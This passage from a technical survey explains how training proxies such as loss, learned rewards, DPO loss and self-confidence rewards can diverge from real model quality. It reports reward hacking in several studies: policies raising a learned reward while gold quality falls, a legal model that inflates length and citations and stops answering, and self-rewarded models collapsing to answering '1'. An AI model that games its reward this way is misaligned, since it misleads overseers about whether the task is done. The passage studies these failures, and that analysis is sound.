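Here θ is the weight before the step, θ′ is its value after the ordinary update, γ is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Many developers use λ = 0.1. Han and colleagues pretrained five groups of models, varying only λ within each group, then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks. The table shows which value of λ gave the lowest held-out pretraining loss and which gave the best average result after fine-tuning on six sets of reasoning problems.

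| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ by pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, choosing by loss gave too small a value of λ. The clearest reversal is in the last group, whose models trained on seven times as much text. Their losses were 2.609 for λ = 0.1, 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0, but the two models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The difference between the first two losses is small enough that another seed might reverse it. The difference between the first and the third, almost 0.1, is about ten times the usual variation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, though that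 study used a smaller model.

Within each group, models with lower loss still tended to get better results. Han and colleagues consider these correlations only suggestive, because no group has more than ten models. Their main finding doesn't depend on these correlations. Stronger decay also helped when they varied the pretraining learning rate and several fine-tuning settings.

The reason stronger decay helps is less certain. Linear probes identified the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from models with stronger decay, so fine-tuning may have had more usable features to start from. Stronger decay also made the attention matrices simpler and reduced the gap between training and validation loss. Han and colleagues observed these differences alongside the better results, but didn't change any of them separately to test whether it was the cause. They also warn that for very large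 models, or models that train for much longer, a lower loss may matter more than being easier to adapt.

### Before reinforcement learning

After fine-tuning on worked examples, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. The usual rule is to start from the fine-tuned checkpoint that solves the most problems at the first attempt. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this rule on programming problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for up to 5.8 epochs with three seeds, saved five checkpoints from each, and gave all of them the same reinforcement learning. The rewards came from running the programs. (The problems that arise when a model generates its own rewards belong to a later section.)

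The table gives averages over the three seeds. "One attempt" is the share of attempts that succeed, and "ten attempts" is the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten tries.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | One attempt, before (%) | Ten attempts, before (%) | Ten attempts, highest during training (%) | Ten attempts, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 16.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
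| 2.9 | 15.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 17.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 18.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |

The checkpoint with the most fine-tuning had the best accuracy before reinforcement learning and the lowest peak during it. Over the 15 observations, the rank correlation between first-attempt accuracy and the later peak was −0.75, so higher accuracy tended to go with a lower peak. The reported p-value is below 0.01, but it treats the observations as independent when each seed supplies five of them. The five checkpoint averages give a ρ of −0.9 and a two-sided p-value of 0.083, as in the first invented example. However, the longest-trained checkpoint did worst with every seed, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that part of the result. The correlation can't show that accuracy itself was a bad sign, because anything else that rises during fine-tuning would have had a similar correlation.

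The size of the effect depends on the test. The peak scores come from checks during training with 20 attempts per problem, while the scores before and after reinforcement learning come from a more careful evaluation with 128. In that evaluation, the best and worst starting checkpoints led to final scores only nine points apart. All five models solved fewer problems within ten attempts after reinforcement learning than before it. The longest-trained checkpoint solved 70.0% within ten attempts before reinforcement learning, more than any of the finished models. Reinforcement learning did improve first-attempt accuracy when it started from the one-epoch checkpoint.

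Aphale and Liu explain the failure by a loss of variety. For each problem, the model makes eight attempts, and training compares each attempt with the average of the group. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare and the group has no effect on the weights. When every attempt succeeds with probability p, this happens with probability

(1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

The result is 19% at p = 0.187, the longest-trained checkpoint's starting accuracy. It rises to 50% at p = 0.083 and 85% at p = 0.02, the accuracy one run from that checkpoint had fallen to after 200 steps. These shares are rough because they use average accuracy on the test problems, which differ from the training problems.

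The formula explains why a model that has fallen so far has trouble recovering, but not why it fell, since about four-fifths of the groups were informative at the start. Aphale and Liu think the cause is low entropy, meaning that the fine-tuned model already put most of its probability on a few continuations and so made very similar attempts. Entropy before reinforcement learning correlated with the later peak at +0.69. But when they raised the entropy of the longest-trained checkpoint with label smoothing, first-attempt accuracy rose to 60% and the later peak fell to 21.4%, the lowest of all. That test used only one seed, but it shows that higher entropy alone isn't enough.

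A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, didn't show the reversal. Its four checkpoints began with first-attempt accuracies of 35% to 41%, far above the level at which most groups become useless. All four improved and ended within about four points of each other. Their ranking by accuracy within ten attempts was the same before and after. On that measure, the five Qwen averages have a ρ of −0.7, so the two models differ, though four and five checkpoints are too few for either correlation to be significant.

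According to Aphale and Liu's summary, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across hundreds of models, fine-tuning for more than two epochs led to worse results after reinforcement learning, and first-attempt accuracy was a weak predictor of those results. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, combined with the loss on held-out examples, explained 94% of the variance. That combination might not have helped with the Qwen checkpoints, which all solved between 90% and 93% of problems within 64 attempts.

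### The same preparation for every model

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, argue that much of the disagreement between loss and benchmark scores arises because developers train their models on different data, some of which resembles the benchmarks much more closely than the rest. A model with a mediocre loss can then get a high score because it was trained on similar questions. They propose giving every model the same training on such questions before testing it.

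The researchers took 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions for five epochs, tried three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on validation questions. This gave 1,464 fine-tuned models, which they tested on the remaining questions. To measure perplexity, they collected text published in 2025 from Wikipedia, the question site StackExchange and scientific preprints, which none of the models could have seen. They calculated the loss per byte and left out four Gemma models for which their software gave unreliable values.

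The table gives average values of Kendall's τ, where positive values indicate agreement. For the right-hand column, each model was fine-tuned before every test, and for the perplexity tests this fine-tuning used similar text.

| Comparison | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark with another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity with one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity with average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |

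Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.48 means that perplexity and a benchmark rank 26% of pairs of models in opposite orders, and a τ of 0.74 means they do so for 13%. Agreement between benchmarks also rose, in 274 of 276 pairs. It rose most for benchmarks that had seemed unusual. The average agreement of NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. If these benchmarks had measured very different abilities, a few epochs of practice should not have made their rankings so similar. This is good evidence that unequal practice explains a large part of the original disagreement.

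Perplexity measured before any fine-tuning was already a good guide to benchmark results after fine-tuning among base models, which have only had pretraining. The agreement was 0.78, compared with 0.51 among instruction-tuned models, which have learned to follow requests. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make general text harder for the model to predict, so it can raise a model on one ranking and lower it on the other. Some of the disagreement in the left-hand column may come from mixing the two kinds of model rather than from practice on particular benchmarks.

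The high agreement is also partly due to the choice of models, which range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters and from GPT-2 to much newer systems. Zhang and colleagues found that a single factor explained 70% of the variance in scores before fine-tuning and 86% after, and that this factor rose with the computing power used in pretraining. Any measure that separates large models pretrained with more computing power from small ones will agree with such a ranking. The agreement would be weaker among models of similar size, for the reasons given in the section on rank correlations.

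Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Most of the remaining benchmarks are multiple-choice, and only two require the model to write its answer. The method also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't provide, and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. Someone who plans to use a model as it is will still care more about its score without fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without it.

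Han and colleagues compared groups of models that had the same pretraining data and fine-tuning and differed only in weight decay. In most groups, the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best after fine-tuning, so differences in training data can't be the reason. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a measure can rank 61 very different models well and still fail to identify the best of ten similar ones.

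## Learned reward and judged quality in preference training

The reinforcement learning in the previous section had a reliable test, because running a program shows whether it solves the problem. No such test shows whether an answer is helpful or a summary is clear, so developers rely on a learned reward, the estimate of people's preferences introduced in the first section.

### From preferences to a reward

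Each item of preference data has a prompt x, a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. A reward model r gives every reply a score, and developers usually assume that the difference between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the reward model's loss as the average negative logarithm of that probability:

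L_R = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred one scores two points higher, it is 0.13.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model, or policy, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β sets how strongly training penalises moving away from that copy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved:

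KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

with the average taken over the policy's own replies. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the policy gives its typical replies about 22,000 times the probability they had at the start, it is 10 nats.

The usual outside measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's reply to one from a baseline model. Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge, but it has its own biases.

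### A reward that keeps rising while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a learned reward. Asking people to rate replies at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies, then optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the policies' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the gold model rose to a peak and then fell.

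They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no weights, but its output still differs from the original model's. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give the KL divergence between the two as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 replies.

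With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The numbers a and b differ between methods and reward models. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

If a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25 nats, where it is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 replies per prompt. With 60,000 replies, the gain would be only 1.16, though the learned reward would be higher than at the peak. If a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a divergence of about 20 nats.

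An engineer who saw only the learned reward would have no sign that the policy had passed its peak. The curves don't show where the peak would be for human judges, because the gold standard was also a reward model. It may have shared faults with the models trained on its labels, and those faults would not lower the gold reward. Its labels were also more consistent than human labels are.

### When an imperfect reward does no harm

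A reward model can give the wrong scores and still lead to the right choices. If it adds 5 points to every reply's score, the ranking stays the same, and so does the model's own loss, because the 5 points cancel in the difference between two scores. Best-of-n picks the same reply, and reinforcement learning has the same best policy, because every policy's average reward goes up by 5. Raw rewards from two reward models therefore aren't comparable, like the losses on different scales in the first section.

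Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks responses. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever scores it assigns.

Even a reward model that ranks some pairs wrongly need not cause a peak and a fall. Wen and colleagues analyse a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in true reward is a fixed share of the gain in learned reward:

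σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

where σ_r² is the variance of the true reward and σ² that of the noise. With equal variances, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and half of any gain in its score is real. The learned reward then exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation still helps. For the true reward to fall, the errors have to be larger for the kinds of reply that optimisation favours, as when a reward model overrates long replies and the policy makes its replies longer and longer.

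Best-of-n experiments by Wen and colleagues show that the choice of a synthetic gold standard can determine whether overoptimisation appears. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. The gold reward hardly fell when the standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all the learned rewards when another model was the standard. This happened even though some pairs of learned reward and gold standard had similar accuracy in the two cases.

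### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective exactly satisfies

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

Putting this into the reward model's loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))]

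- π(y_w|x) and π(y_l|x) are the probabilities that the policy in training gives to the preferred and rejected replies.
- π_ref(y_w|x) and π_ref(y_l|x) are the probabilities from the frozen starting model, which DPO calls the reference model.
- β is the same constant as in the RLHF objective.
- The whole expression inside σ is the reward margin. It shows how much more the policy has raised the preferred reply than the rejected one, relative to the reference.

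DPO averages its loss over a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy doesn't need to generate text during training. The margin is zero at the start, so every DPO run begins with a loss of 0.69.

The loss falls when training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected reply remains more likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.001 and the rejected one 0.010, and training moves these to 0.002 and 0.008. With β = 1, the margin is log 2 − log 0.8 = 0.92 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.34, but the policy is still four times as likely to write the rejected reply.

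Chen and colleagues call the share of pairs in which the preferred reply is at least as likely the ranking accuracy. They prove that a pair is in the right order exactly when its loss is at most

−log σ(βc), where c = log(π_ref(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_w|x))

In the example, the loss would have to fall to 0.095. For whole replies of many tokens, c can be much larger. With β = 0.1, c = 10 requires a loss of 0.31, and c = 50 requires 0.007. Two pairs with the same loss can therefore differ in whether the model ranks them correctly.

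Several published chat models had ranking accuracies below 60% on most of the common preference datasets. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after a correction for length. The correction is needed because people usually prefer the longer reply, which has a lower probability because it has more tokens. A model that perfectly optimized the same objective would have ranked almost all the pairs correctly, so most of the gap comes from training that didn't reach that optimum.

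When Chen and colleagues trained their own models with DPO, the loss fell steadily, mostly because the margin widened on pairs that were already in the right order. When the Pythia-2.8B model reached its lowest validation loss, training had corrected the order of fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order.

### When ranking accuracy and win rate part

Chen and colleagues followed Pythia-2.8B through one epoch of DPO to see how ranking accuracy, which depends on replies somebody else wrote, relates to win rate, which depends on the policy's own replies. They used GPT-4 to judge the model's replies to 500 prompts. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but once the weights had moved far enough from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy continued to rise.

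The loss on held-out pairs was still falling at that point, so choosing a checkpoint by validation loss would not have avoided the decline. The same thing happened across a second set of runs, which differed in how strongly the reference model's probabilities counted in the loss. Ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better when those probabilities counted more.

The evidence comes from one preference dataset and one model size, and the prompts for the win rate came from the training data. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about ±4 points, which makes it hard to tell exactly where the two measures start to disagree. Chen and colleagues speculate that widening the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

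*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives a more general reason to expect such disagreements. Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for any measure of a model trained on preferences. The measure must score a reply higher the more likely people are to prefer it, and it must weight replies by how often the model produces them. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that first rescales the preference probabilities, meets both requirements.

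DPO's loss fails the second requirement because it uses a fixed set of pairs. Zhang and Ranganath describe a case with three possible replies to one prompt, A, B and C. People always prefer A to B, and both to C. The starting model almost never writes C, so the preference data only compare A with B. The numbers here are invented. The losses use β = 1, and win rates are against the starting model, with ties counting as half.

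| Model | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 50 |
| Model R | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Model S | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 7 |

Model S has the lowest loss because it makes A nine times as likely as B, but it has the worst win rate because nine out of ten of its replies are C, which appears nowhere in the data. Held-out pairs that also compared only A with B would not reveal the problem. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on Model S's own replies, would reveal it, since it is 3.9 nats.

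Collecting new pairs from the current policy throughout training would bring C into the data, but the loss and the win rate could still disagree. Zhang and Ranganath construct two policies with losses of 0.59 and 0.64 on such data. The one with the lower loss has a win rate about a point lower and is slightly farther from the reference model. This example proves that disagreement is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary DPO training, where most of the changes in probability may be harmless.

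Zhang and Ranganath recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss. They expected methods that optimise win rate directly to do better, because their objective is the outside measure itself. RLHF is one of these methods under the Bradley–Terry model, but in their experiments with Pythia-2.8B it raised win rate much less than the best solution to its objective would have.

Across 72 variants of direct win-rate optimisation, lower training loss was associated with a higher test win rate (p = 0.00008). With that many runs, this p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.45 in magnitude. The correlation may be weak partly because the variants used different values of β and different transformations of the preference probability, so their losses were not on the same scale.

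### Choosing a reward model by its accuracy

Developers who use RLHF have to choose a reward model before they train the policy. They usually compare candidates by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks as people did. Accuracy is an outside measure of the reward model, but developers want it to predict the quality of the policy after training.

Wen and colleagues tested that prediction with their ten reward models. For each pair of a learned reward and a gold standard, they optimised one policy against the learned reward and another against the gold standard, then calculated the first policy's gain in gold reward as a share of the second's. The table shows how well accuracy predicted that share. Their reinforcement learning used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) without a KL penalty.

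| Method | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PPO | 0.61 | 0.47 |

More accurate reward models tended to give better policies, but the values of τ imply that, ignoring ties, ranking by accuracy put about 17% of pairs in the wrong order for best-of-n and 27% for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and note that equally accurate reward models could produce very different policies. The ten reward models make 90 combinations, but these aren't independent. The models also differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so the correlation might be stronger or weaker for reward models that differ in other ways.

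Measuring accuracy on prompts similar to those in the target task helped only sometimes. For mathematics, accuracy on mathematical prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the best-of-n result but only 0.15 with the PPO result.

Razin and colleagues explain why an accurate reward model can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. Suppose a policy writes two replies equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models are equally accurate, but the variance of the reward is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Training with the second model favours the better reply only weakly, so the policy changes slowly.

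They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the bound is about 12 times as high for the second reward model. Multiplying all its scores by 40 would remove this difference, so they put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, a low variance means that the scores of the replies the policy is likely to write are close together compared with those of other replies.

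Their main experiment used six reward models to train Pythia-2.8B, with another reward model as the gold standard. They trained five on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from an existing dataset, and made the sixth by compressing the gold standard's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Variance of the reward | Accuracy, policy's own replies | Accuracy, dataset replies |
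|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own replies | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed gold standard | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squeezed gold standard had perfect accuracy but raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one epoch, the rank correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.71 for variance, 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's own replies, and −0.54 for accuracy on the dataset replies. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83.

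With six reward models, a correlation has to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of these four does. The design also makes it hard to separate variance from accuracy. The five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own replies, so the two predict the gain equally well among those models. Only the artificial sixth model distinguishes them. Accuracy on the dataset replies is strongly negatively correlated with variance (ρ = −0.94), so its negative correlation with the gain may be weak evidence about accuracy itself.

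The experiment shows that perfect accuracy isn't enough for fast training, but speed is only part of what matters. For about the first two epochs, training on some learned rewards worked better than training directly on the gold reward, but with longer training their gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

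### RewardBench 2

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, of 113 reward models. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct reply out of four, on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. They scored each reward model on the benchmark, then used it to choose among 16 replies from the same language model on seven other tests. The Pearson correlation between benchmark score and average result on those tests was 0.87. For normally distributed data, a correlation of that size means that about 16% of pairs of reward models would be in opposite orders on the two measures.

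This is strong evidence for best-of-n, strengthened by the wide range of reward models and the similarity of the two tests. In both, a reward model picks from a short list of finished replies.

The benchmark was much less useful with PPO. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which initially averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. The weakest reward models gave worse results, as the benchmark predicted. But among reward models suited to the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of similar quality, about level with a DPO version of the same model, which averaged 60.3.

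A rank correlation within that flat range would be very weak evidence. With eight reward models, ρ would be at least 0.3 in absolute value nearly half the time even if benchmark score and policy score were unrelated. A ρ of −0.3 has an approximate 95% interval from −0.84 to +0.53, so it would not establish that better reward models train worse policies. The policies' scores are also so close that small changes between seeds or checkpoints could reorder them. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint across several settings, which may have narrowed the differences further.

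The match between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Policy scores dropped clearly when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used for PPO. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores failed to help. Razin and colleagues similarly found that the best public reward model depended on which language model they were training. They prove that this can happen because a reward model may separate one policy's likely replies well and another's hardly at all. It is unknown whether that explains the drops in *RewardBench 2*.

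Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, instead of downloading the reward model itself. Developers can still use the benchmark to rule out bad candidates, but they have to train and test policies to choose among the good ones.

### A legal model that stopped answering

The reward can also rise because the policy no longer does the task. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks. They deliberately chose a bad reward, using a hand-written formula rather than a learned model. The formula rewarded the number of citations (with a weight of 1.0), the number of legal terms (0.7) and the length of the reply (0.3), and gave no credit for correctness. As in Aphale and Liu's experiments, the model made eight attempts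 at each question, and training compared each attempt with the group's average.

During training, the smoothed reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The researchers tested the model before and after on 320 questions that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of replies with an answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
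| Average citations | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |

The missing answers explain the whole drop, since 0.109 × 0.657 = 0.072. The model had to end each reply with a line giving its answer, and no reply could exceed 256 tokens. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Replies grew from 136 tokens early in training to an average of about 250 in the second half, so many probably ended before the answer line.

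It isn't clear whether the model lost any legal ability. The higher accuracy among answered questions is based on only about 35 replies. On a smaller set of 84 questions, this accuracy fell from 54% to 20%, but after training the model answered only five of them. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran into the token limit. Testing it again with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations.

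The choice of outside measure affects how serious the failure looks. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a score that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Going by the figures in the table, this score fell only from 0.10 to 0.03 on the 320 questions, because a model that guesses and a model that doesn't answer both score about zero. They also checked whether citations had a plausible form, and every case name they extracted from the trained model's replies to the smaller set passed. This check can't show whether the cases exist, which would require searching a legal database.

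## Models rewarded by their own confidence or agreement

In the legal experiment, researchers wrote the formula for the reward, but they can also use the model's own outputs as the reward to train it on questions that have no answer key. The model writes several solutions to each question, and training favours either the answer that most of them agree on or the solutions in which the model is most confident. As with a separate reward model, this reward can keep rising after quality has peaked, but here the standard for judging solutions also changes as the model changes.

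### The majority-vote reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use the majority answer in place of the correct one. The model writes n solutions y₁, …, yₙ to a question, and a program extracts the final answer from each. If m is the most common answer, the reward is

r(yᵢ) = 1 if answer(yᵢ) = m, and 0 otherwise

The method relies on the most common of many answers usually being right more often than a single answer. But the reward formula doesn't include the correct answer. A model that answers 1 to every question always agrees with itself, so each of its solutions earns the maximum reward, even though its accuracy is only the share of questions whose answer is 1. Because all its solutions earn the same reward, the majority reward also doesn't push the model to change its answers.

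Rewards for confidence have the same fault. A common one is based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum is over all tokens v. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69, and if their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.06. The reward is the negative of the average entropy over the tokens of a solution. A model that is certain of every token it writes earns the maximum of zero, whatever it writes.

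### Evidence that confidence helps

Rewarding a model for its own confidence can still work well. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call RENT, to train six models on mathematics and science questions. In the two runs for which they plot both measures, accuracy rose along with confidence.

Models sometimes lose marks only because they write an answer in the wrong format, so the researchers also trained models with a reward for the correct format alone. They tried a random reward and the majority-vote reward on just one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

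| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

The entropy reward raised the average by 7.5 points, but a random reward raised it by 2.6, so about a third of the improvement didn't depend on confidence predicting correctness. The largest gain was on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. AIME has only 30 problems, so the entropy reward's 11-point lead over the format reward amounts to between three and four problems.

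Across six models and five tests, the entropy reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. Three of the five exceptions were on GSM8K, the only test where Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested the models on different questions. One model gained 10 points there over the format reward, but the other five changed by a point or less. Those five had little room to improve because they already got about 75% to 96% of the questions right. The results on the other four tests show that a model can improve on a set of questions by practising on them without the answers, which is useful but doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to new questions.

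### A peak followed by a collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained for longer on new questions. They used the majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 competition problems. Each training step used 16 problems and 32 solutions to each. They then measured the model's accuracy on three other sets of competition problems.

At first, accuracy rose about as fast as it did in a run that used the correct answers. It peaked at roughly twice the untrained model's accuracy after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen at most about 55% of the problems. Then it collapsed, while the run with correct answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every problem, along with some unrelated words. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the model got almost none of them right and did worse than it had before training.

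When accuracy fell, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B at first performed as well as it did when trained with correct answers, and declined only after more than two passes through the data.

### How the majority reward sharpens a model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the failures by sharpening, which means that training makes the model's most likely answers even more likely. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. If training fully optimises the majority reward with a KL penalty of strength β, that probability becomes

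p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

In practice, each training step goes only part of the way.

Suppose a model answers Question A correctly in 60% of its samples. On Question B, 40% of its samples are correct, 50% give the same wrong answer, and 10% give various other wrong answers. The table shows what happens if β = 1 and each round starts from the previous round's result.

| Round | Question A, correct (%) | Question B, correct (%) | Question B, common wrong answer (%) | Average reward | Average accuracy (%) |
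|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 0.55 | 50 |
| 1 | 80 | 22 | 73 | 0.77 | 51 |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 88 | 0.90 | 51 |
| 3 | 97 | 4 | 95 | 0.96 | 50 |

Accuracy approaches 100% on Question A and 0% on Question B. The reward almost doubles, but average accuracy hardly changes. Training reinforces the most common answer, even if it makes up less than half of the samples. If the wrong answers to Question B were all different, the correct answer would be the most common at 40%, and training would push its share towards 100%.

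The calculation assumes that the model writes enough solutions to show which answer it is most likely to give. With only eight solutions, if the other 40% of answers on Question A were all the same wrong answer, that answer would be the most common 17% of the time and tie for most common another 23%.

He et al. prove that if the most common answer to a question never changes during training, its probability approaches 1. Accuracy then ends up equal to the share of questions whose most common answer was right at the start. In a set with seven questions like A and three like B, it would rise from 54% to 70%. Training therefore raises accuracy if the model's most common answers are mostly right and lowers it if they are mostly wrong, which is what the paper means by confidence matching correctness.

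In one experiment, researchers trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

But sharpening alone can't explain a model that answers 1 to everything, because such a model also fails on questions like A. Its most common answers must have changed, and the proof assumes they don't. The formula treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for every question, so an update that makes an answer more likely for one question can make it more likely for others.

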